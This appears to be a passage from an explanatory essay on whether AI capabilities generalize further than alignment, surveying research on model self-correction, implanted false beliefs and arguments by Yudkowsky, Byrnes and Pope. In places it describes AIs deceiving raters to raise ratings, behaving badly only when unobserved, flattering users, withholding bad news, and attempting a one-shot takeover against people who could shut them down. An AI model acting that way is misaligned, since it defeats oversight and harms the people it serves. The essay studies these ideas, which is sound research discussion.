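For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors and 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent. Across 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent on average.

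The large effect of one word suggests that the models could correct themselves but weren't doing so. Tsui attributes this failure to their training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five common sets of such examples, the typical answer contained no words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 and 170 of these words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent, even though the tests were mathematical and nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

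Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own replies. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5 per cent of the errors planted in its replies. That rose to 79 per cent when "Wait" was added after the error, and to 89 per cent with reasoning turned on. Leading developers now mostly offer models that reason first, so the 64.5 per cent figure is probably far too high for current systems. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

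The planted errors were not really the models' own, but Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. The models missed roughly nine in ten of these wherever they appeared, and caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent when they appeared in a user's message. Tsui points out that the models may not have known better in those cases. If so, the word "Wait" can't help much, because the models would recheck their answers using the same faulty knowledge.

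A theoretical follow-up appeared in July 2026. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a disturbance that grows or shrinks as the model writes. They use a number ρ for the growth and claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to restore self-correction if its strength exceeds

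(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so it sets no real requirement in exactly the cases where there is a blind spot to remove. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge this. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, where no blind spot exists under their own theory. In their proof, they also derive the opposite condition, that the word's strength must be below the threshold, and then reverse it. The paper therefore adds little to Tsui's explanation from training data.

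### Does a new label make a better checker?

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how the label on a mistake affects whether a model catches it. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the step word for word, labelled as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 never pointed out the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87 per cent of them when they also appeared as memories. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the labels produced a statistically significant increase in how often the model caught the error, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points.

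These figures count only explicit corrections. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step, so the new label increased explicit corrections more than it improved the final answers. Repeating a claim separately also draws attention to it, whatever its label. Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart accounted for part of the increase in one model. Each combination had only 30 problems, and the models with reasoning turned on gained much less than most of the others.

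A model may also be too lenient when it reviews its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, which suggests that models somehow recognize their own work and don't merely respond to being told it is theirs. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing the work in a new session that has no record of writing it. That should help with leniency, but the new session runs on the same parameters and so has the same false beliefs.

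One comparison suggests that more accurate models may have more trouble fixing the errors they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model did, and hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors. Suppose a weak model makes 40 errors in 100 problems and fixes 10 on a second look, while a strong model makes 20 and fixes 3. The weak model has corrected 25 per cent of its errors and has 30 left, while the strong one has corrected 15 per cent and has 17 left. A model can therefore become more accurate overall while correcting a smaller share of its errors, because it no longer makes the easy ones. The comparison covers too few models to establish a general trend.

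Very little of this research covers the strongest models of 2026. An exception is *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which studies six frontier models that misjudged the age of an answer's author. It compares a model's explanation of its error with the same model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that a model can explain an error sensibly and be no less likely to make it elsewhere.

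### False facts that survive scrutiny

The errors in these tests were mostly slips that a model could detect by redoing the sum. A false belief about the world is harder to catch this way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such beliefs in models to see whether the models would give them up.

Researchers chose 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The trained model repeated the baking claim and also applied it in other tasks. It used the wrong temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven, and the false belief affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on oven maintenance.

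The researchers then tried to talk the model out of its beliefs. They told it that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, which lowered its belief only slightly. They asked it to find the mistake in a passage containing the false claim, and it usually failed. They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four rounds, pointing out contradictions. The model mostly held its position, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that the claim was true.

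More thinking did not help either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was told to think critically at various lengths, up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. These changes were usually towards the truth when the claim was absurd, but away from it when the claim was plausible. In one case the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

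Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. One model was trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so that doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. It used this law in physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. As with the faulty logarithm, the false law was easier to catch because so much else in physics depends on the true one.

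Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs that more capable models would resist false claims. In several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The researchers also added a notice to the top of every training document identifying it as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened only the most absurd beliefs. The models could identify the notice when asked about it, but training changed their beliefs anyway.

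This is the strongest evidence here against easy self-repair, but it has clear limits. The forty thousand documents all agree, so they make a far more consistent case than there is for most popular misconceptions. The main scrutiny consisted of thinking and arguing, which don't show how a cake turns out. An agent that ran an oven and saw the results would have new evidence, which is the subject of Good's theorem. The researchers also suggest that nobody has yet trained models to question their deeply held beliefs. Future training might do so, although they think the skill may not be useful enough in ordinary tasks for developers to work on it much.

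### The model that disputed the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that corrected a false belief once it could search the web. He had early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, the model accused him of trying to trick it and pointed to supposed signs that the evidence was fake. He then realized that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned the tool on, the model looked up the news, expressed astonishment and apologized.

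Its resistance was less foolish than it sounds, because people do try to trick chatbots. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the year is 2025. It expects to see such articles for certain if that is so, and 5 per cent of the time from a prankster if it isn't. After seeing the articles, it should raise the chance to only

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 per cent

Now suppose the model puts the chance of a search engine returning convincing but false 2025 news at only 1 in 10,000. The search alone would raise the probability it assigns to the year being 2025 from 1 per cent to 99. The model kept its mistaken belief throughout the argument because it could dismiss the user's evidence as false, and it dropped the belief when it had a source much harder to fake.

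### Where the correction goes

Gemini's correction did not change its parameters, so a new conversation with search turned off would have started from the same belief about the date. Whether a repair lasts depends on where the system stores it, and current AI systems have three main places to do so.

The *context* is the text that a model can read during a session, including the conversation and any search results. A correction there takes effect at once but disappears when the session ends, and it doesn't reach the thousands of other sessions that may be running on the same parameters. A model that has the wrong year therefore has to discover the mistake again in each session, while a person needs to discover it only once.

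Facts given in the context also seem less firmly established in a model than facts learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues tried to create false beliefs with persuasive instructions alone, the model used the false claims in its work much as the trained model did, but it often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tested an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that was given a false fact in its instructions. When the model went along with the claim, it usually cited the instructions as its source. Its internal activity also contained more traces of words such as "false" and "wrong", and only 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions treated the fact as its own knowledge.

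Further training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact stated in the instructions, raised this to 86 per cent for facts that were new to the model. Even then, the model gave up these beliefs under pressure more readily than beliefs that Sutradhar and Roger had trained in one at a time. Their models were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

In both experiments, the falsehood was in the context and the truth was in the parameters. When a model is corrected, the falsehood is usually in the parameters and the truth is in the context. If built-in beliefs have the advantage whether or not they are true, a model may accept a correction and then drift back to its old belief, or drop the correction when someone argues against it. The truth also has an advantage, because further searches and tests will keep supporting it. Neither experiment compared the strength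 of these two effects.

An agent can also save notes in a file and read them in later sessions, but a note helps only if the agent opens the file at the right moment. A warning about first digits doesn't help a model that calculates a logarithm without suspecting that it has a problem with logarithms. Notes can also preserve mistakes. By default, the models that Chen and colleagues tested adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3 per cent of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed this resistance. An agent instructed to rely on its notes could keep repeating an error long after the session that produced it.

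A correction in the *weights*, the parameters that training adjusts, reaches every later session. Suppose a model runs 100,000 sessions a day, 1 per cent of them involve the faulty rule about logarithms, and in nine out of ten of those the model detects the error and takes two minutes to correct it. It will spend 30 hours a day repeating that correction and still give 100 wrong answers. Retraining the model once could remove the rule from all later sessions.

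Today developers normally make such repairs. They can collect sessions in which the model found its mistake and train it to give the corrected answer from the start. An agent with access to its own training could in principle do the same, and by Omohundro's argument it would have a reason to. The repair may correct only some cases of the mistake, as happened with KataGo. It also depends on the model having detected the error in some session. If a model gives 450°F as the temperature in every cake recipe and nothing in its work contradicts it, its records will contain thousands of recipes with the wrong temperature and no corrections, and training on those records would strengthen the belief.

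## Do lasting false beliefs weaken the case that capabilities generalize further?

A model that gives 450°F as the temperature in every cake recipe may never lose that belief, but it could still be a brilliant chemist or hacker. Examples of lasting error therefore don't automatically damage Yudkowsky's argument. The damage depends on which of these claims his premise about beliefs makes:

- Reality corrects all false beliefs.
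- Reality corrects the false beliefs that stop an agent from achieving its aims.
- Reality corrects beliefs more than it corrects values.

Reality does not correct all false beliefs, as the accountant's mistake about the Great Wall shows. It corrects beliefs that an agent needs for its aims more reliably, but not always. The seaweed farmers lost income for years because they ignored the size of their pods, and KataGo misjudged rings even though it needed to judge them correctly to win.

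"Capabilities generalize further than alignment" is a comparison, so it requires only that reality corrects beliefs more than values. That can be true even if many false beliefs last, provided that unwanted values last even more often. But Yudkowsky also concludes that advanced AI will be dangerous, and a comparison alone can't establish that. If a system's skills fail in 90 per cent of new situations and its good behaviour fails in 99 per cent, its capabilities have generalized further than its alignment, but it is too incompetent in most new situations to threaten anyone. To be dangerous, a system must also be right about most of what its plans depend on.

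### Errors that cost the agent nothing

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that a false belief doesn't make an agent less capable if it never affects the agent's results. Two chess programs that differ only in their beliefs about the Moon play the same moves and win the same games. This reply seems right. False beliefs of this kind refute the premise as Yudkowsky words it, but not his conclusion that capabilities generalize further.

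Errors that mostly harm people other than whoever makes them are a little different. Caplan's voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about a policy that does the whole country great harm. If millions of copies of one AI voted and all shared one aim, a mistake they had in common could decide the result. They would bear the whole loss to that aim, so they would have much more reason than the voter to check. But a chatbot that flatters its users may never bear any of the harm. The flattery is bad for the users, but it doesn't make the chatbot less capable of getting what it pursues.

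### Plans that have to work the first time

An error can be harmless throughout training and do great harm afterwards, just as the farmer's belief that the earth is flat could become dangerous if he had to navigate at sea. The things Soares expects an advanced AI to do would involve rare, new or one-time situations, and beliefs about such situations have been corrected least. This is a serious problem for the argument, because its conclusion is about how well capabilities generalize to these situations.

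Suppose each step of a 20-step plan depends on a separate belief about something new. If each belief has a 99 per cent chance of being right, there is an 82 per cent chance that all 20 are right. If each has a 90 per cent chance, this falls to 12 per cent. In a laboratory, an agent can usually notice which step failed and try again, but an AI that tried to seize control from people who could switch it off might get only one attempt.

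According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central challenge in giving an advanced AI safe motivations is that developers can't safely and directly test whether they have succeeded. An AI with unsafe motivations also couldn't safely test whether a takeover would work.

An AI could still learn a lot from safer tests, because new situations, such as both cooling pumps failing at once, are mostly made of familiar parts. Astronauts, for example, flew around the Moon before anyone landed on it. So the problem of one-time situations weakens the prediction of sudden, flawless mastery more than the prediction that AI will become very capable wherever it can practise. The problem also offers limited comfort, since an AI that overrated its chances might attempt a takeover, fail, and do enormous harm in the process.

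### Idle beliefs and idle values

Values can also be idle, meaning they make no difference to what their holder does in the situations it meets. In the video game where the coin was always at the end of the level, the agent would have behaved the same whether it was pursuing the coin or the end.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. The networks could differ in what they represent as true or in what they pursue. Gradient descent can't favour either network if their losses are the same.

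Suppose a delivery robot never meets snow or a lost wallet in training. It wrongly believes that snow gives good grip, and it would keep any wallet it found. Neither fault affects its score, so training doesn't correct either one. Yudkowsky's third premise, that many goals fit the same training record, therefore applies equally to beliefs. Training alone doesn't make the robot's beliefs that don't affect its score any more reliable than its values that don't affect it.

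Training can also correct values that do affect behaviour. In the comments on *Will capabilities generalise more*, a 2022 post by Ramana Kumar, one person objects that losses based on human preferences "hit back" at bad values, just as losses based on facts do at bad beliefs. The reply is that such a loss doesn't capture what people really want, since an AI can raise its ratings by deceiving the raters. If developers penalize the robot whenever they see it keep a wallet, it may learn to keep wallets only when nobody is watching.

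A training loss can reward factual errors too, though understanding the world still helps a model do well on almost any loss. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that good values might even lower a model's score. An AI with human-like empathy might spend part of its training wondering whether it ought to be doing endless maths problems, and score worse than one that just does them. The post offers this as a possibility, without experimental evidence.

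### When the robot meets snow and a wallet

If training treats idle beliefs and idle values alike, any difference between them has to appear later. On the first snowy day, the robot slides into a hedge and delivers its parcel late. It wants to deliver parcels on time, so it has a reason to learn that snow is slippery. Then it finds a wallet and keeps it. It still arrives on time, so by its own standards nothing has gone wrong and it has no reason to change.

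*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this point about AI in general, and notes that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder. Reflection could even remove a value that people like. An AI that started with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth.

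The robot would have a reason to change if it wanted to have the values its developers intended. Once it learned that they disapproved of keeping the wallet, it would regard doing so as a failure. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts this, but replies that developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions. That's true, but they might not then have to instil every other value separately, just as training doesn't have to supply each true belief in Yudkowsky's argument.

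Some people have hoped to improve an AI's values by convincing it, falsely, that it already wants a wonderful future for humanity, so that it would rebuild itself to match. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* dismisses this because an AI able to rebuild itself so reliably would probably realize that somebody was fooling it. That is plausible, but assumes the AI would correct a false belief about itself. People and current models are often poor at this, even with the relevant results in front of them.

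The contrast between snow and wallets may be weaker evidence than it seems, because snow is an easy case. The failure is immediate, the robot survives it, and the snow is obviously the cause. The robot might never correct a false belief that kept it off a good road, or one that let it blame late deliveries on traffic. Current models also often keep false beliefs from training unless they get new evidence.

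Suppose a system enters a new setting with 100 false beliefs and 100 unwanted values that matter there, and it corrects none of the values by itself. If it corrects 80 of the beliefs, 20 false beliefs and 100 unwanted values remain. If it corrects only 20 beliefs, 80 false beliefs and 100 unwanted values remain. If its developers then correct 40 of the values, more false beliefs remain than unwanted values. This count is crude, since one unwanted value may matter more than all the false beliefs together, but it shows that the difference depends on how many errors the system corrects by itself and how many its developers correct.

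Developers currently make nearly all lasting changes to AI systems, and they can choose to work on values as well as beliefs. For closely supervised systems, the difference between beliefs and values therefore gives fairly weak support to the argument that capabilities generalize further. The support is much stronger for a system that gets frequent, clear results from its work and can change its own parameters without people checking the changes.

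### Experiment and discernment

An agent may be able to discover a mistake without suffering its consequences. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, distinguishes judging ideas by new evidence from judging them by internal *discernment*, a sense of whether they are plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Natural selection relies entirely on results. At the other extreme, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without new data or a computer to check their proofs.

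Most intellectual progress uses both evidence and discernment. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Researchers need discernment to decide what to measure and what the measurements mean. He points out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

Byrnes imagines a sceptic who objects that fields such as moral philosophy and military strategy are a mess precisely because they lack a clear external test. He thinks the objection has some truth but is much too strong. In a footnote, he suggests that evidence also serves to convince people with poor discernment, and says that without it, bad ideas in philosophy persist forever.

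Discernment can check beliefs that no experiment has tested, which helps with the problem of one-time situations. But it works by comparing a belief with other beliefs, so it can expose the wrong logarithm but is less help to the overconfident baker, whose false opinion of the town fits his other beliefs.

Byrnes expects capabilities to pull ahead once an AI can produce new ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without people. Such an AI would keep inventing new options for itself, as humans did with ice cream and contraception, and so move further from the situations its developers had tested. Its methods of finding the truth would still work, because they work in any orderly universe, but it would have no comparable way to check whether its new aims were good. He did not think the AI systems of the time could develop ideas this way to any significant degree, partly because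 what they worked out did not accumulate.

An AI could also apply its discernment to its values and notice that they conflict. Suppose it values both honesty and pleasing its users, and a user asks for praise of a bad poem. It can make its values consistent by dropping either one or by ranking one above the other. By contrast, if two calculations of a logarithm disagree, at most one is right, and further work will show which, if either. Consistency alone doesn't favour the kinder set of values, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that more than one goal can survive reflection.

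### Reasons to expect alignment to carry over

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Training text is full of people discussing their values, and developers can often turn a language model into a judge of replies by adding a small component. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can also assume, to be safe, that it would be bad. Byrnes illustrates the argument by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one.

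These are good reasons to expect an AI to know what people would approve of in new situations, which Yudkowsky already accepts, but they don't show whether the AI would act on that knowledge. The judges that developers train also sometimes prefer replies that endorse a user's mistake. Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement depends on whether people will keep supervising AI at every step, which would let them clarify what they want each time a new option appears. He expects people eventually to build systems that work without that supervision, and he leans towards pessimism.

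Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the comparison between AI training and evolution. He estimates that a human brain updates about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that this explains why human abilities grew suddenly, and that AI training has no similar loss of learning that could be fixed to produce such a jump.

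He also denies that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. A person born today learns from today's world, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. If he is right, the human taste for contraception and junk food is weak evidence of how a trained AI will behave in a new environment. That would remove one of Yudkowsky's main examples, but not the problem of idle values, which doesn't depend on evolution.

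Pope also doubts that capabilities will generalize as far as Soares expects. He thinks an AI will struggle to become competent in a new field without gathering data from it, just as scientific theory gets only so far without experiments. This fits the evidence that beliefs about untested situations often go uncorrected. Byrnes replies that one can't measure an AI's progress by counting its new experiments, since a discerning researcher can find a great deal in published data that nobody has analysed properly. Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances will ruin any of the techniques. He urges researchers to test this prediction.

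Two reports from OpenAI in 2026 reached different results on how far trained alignment generalizes. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well with one trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly. The models differed on multiple-choice questions close to those stories, but after further training in reasoning they behaved much alike in most realistic conversations and, on average, no differently when acting as agents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, instead rewarded a model for good conduct, such as honesty and caution, in 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning. It beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 outside tests. When the rewarded conversations were all about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests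 on other subjects, including cheating at programming tasks. It also refused more requests, but it still did better on the questions that both models answered. Rewarding conduct may therefore work better than training on stories about it, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may draw on the same honesty that they trained, so it is unclear how far the tests were from the training. Neither report covers a system that invents its own options and changes itself.

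### Errors about what people want

An AI that means well can still treat people badly if it is wrong about what they want. Reality will correct some of these errors quickly. A robot cook that wrongly thinks a family dislikes garlic will find out when they ask for more of it. But people's wishes can be much harder to establish than physical facts, such as that snow is slippery. One comment on *Will capabilities generalise more* points out that what people say they want, what they choose, how satisfied they feel at the time and what they prefer in hindsight often conflict. A man may say he wants to eat less sugar, order pudding every night, enjoy it, and regret it at fifty. A cook that learned only from what he ate would conclude that he wanted the pudding.

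Another commenter replies that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably say they don't want to be killed. That seems right, and it suggests a capable AI would not make the most catastrophic mistakes about people's wishes out of ignorance.

Subtler mistakes could last. An AI that believes its users can't cope with bad news will keep such news from them, and so will never see them cope. An AI can also make a false belief about people come true. If the cook wrongly thinks the children love sugar and sweetens every meal for years, they may come to love it, and their requests will then seem to confirm that the cook was right all along. The commenters treat changing what people want as one way training on human feedback can fail.

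Correcting an AI's belief about people doesn't by itself change what the AI ultimately values. An AI cook that wants to please the family will use more garlic once it learns that they like it. One that wants high ratings will do the same, and may also learn that complimenting the parents raises its ratings. One that wants only to use as little gas as possible will ignore the family's taste for garlic unless it affects how much gas the cook uses.

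If the cook wants to please the family, though, every correction brings its behaviour closer to what they want, without further training of its values. If developers could reliably give an AI a goal of this kind, its conduct would improve as its beliefs did, at least where people's wishes were clear. Capabilities would then generalize much less far beyond alignment. But it would be hard to tell whether developers had succeeded, since a cook that wants to please the family and one that wants high ratings may serve the same dinners throughout training.
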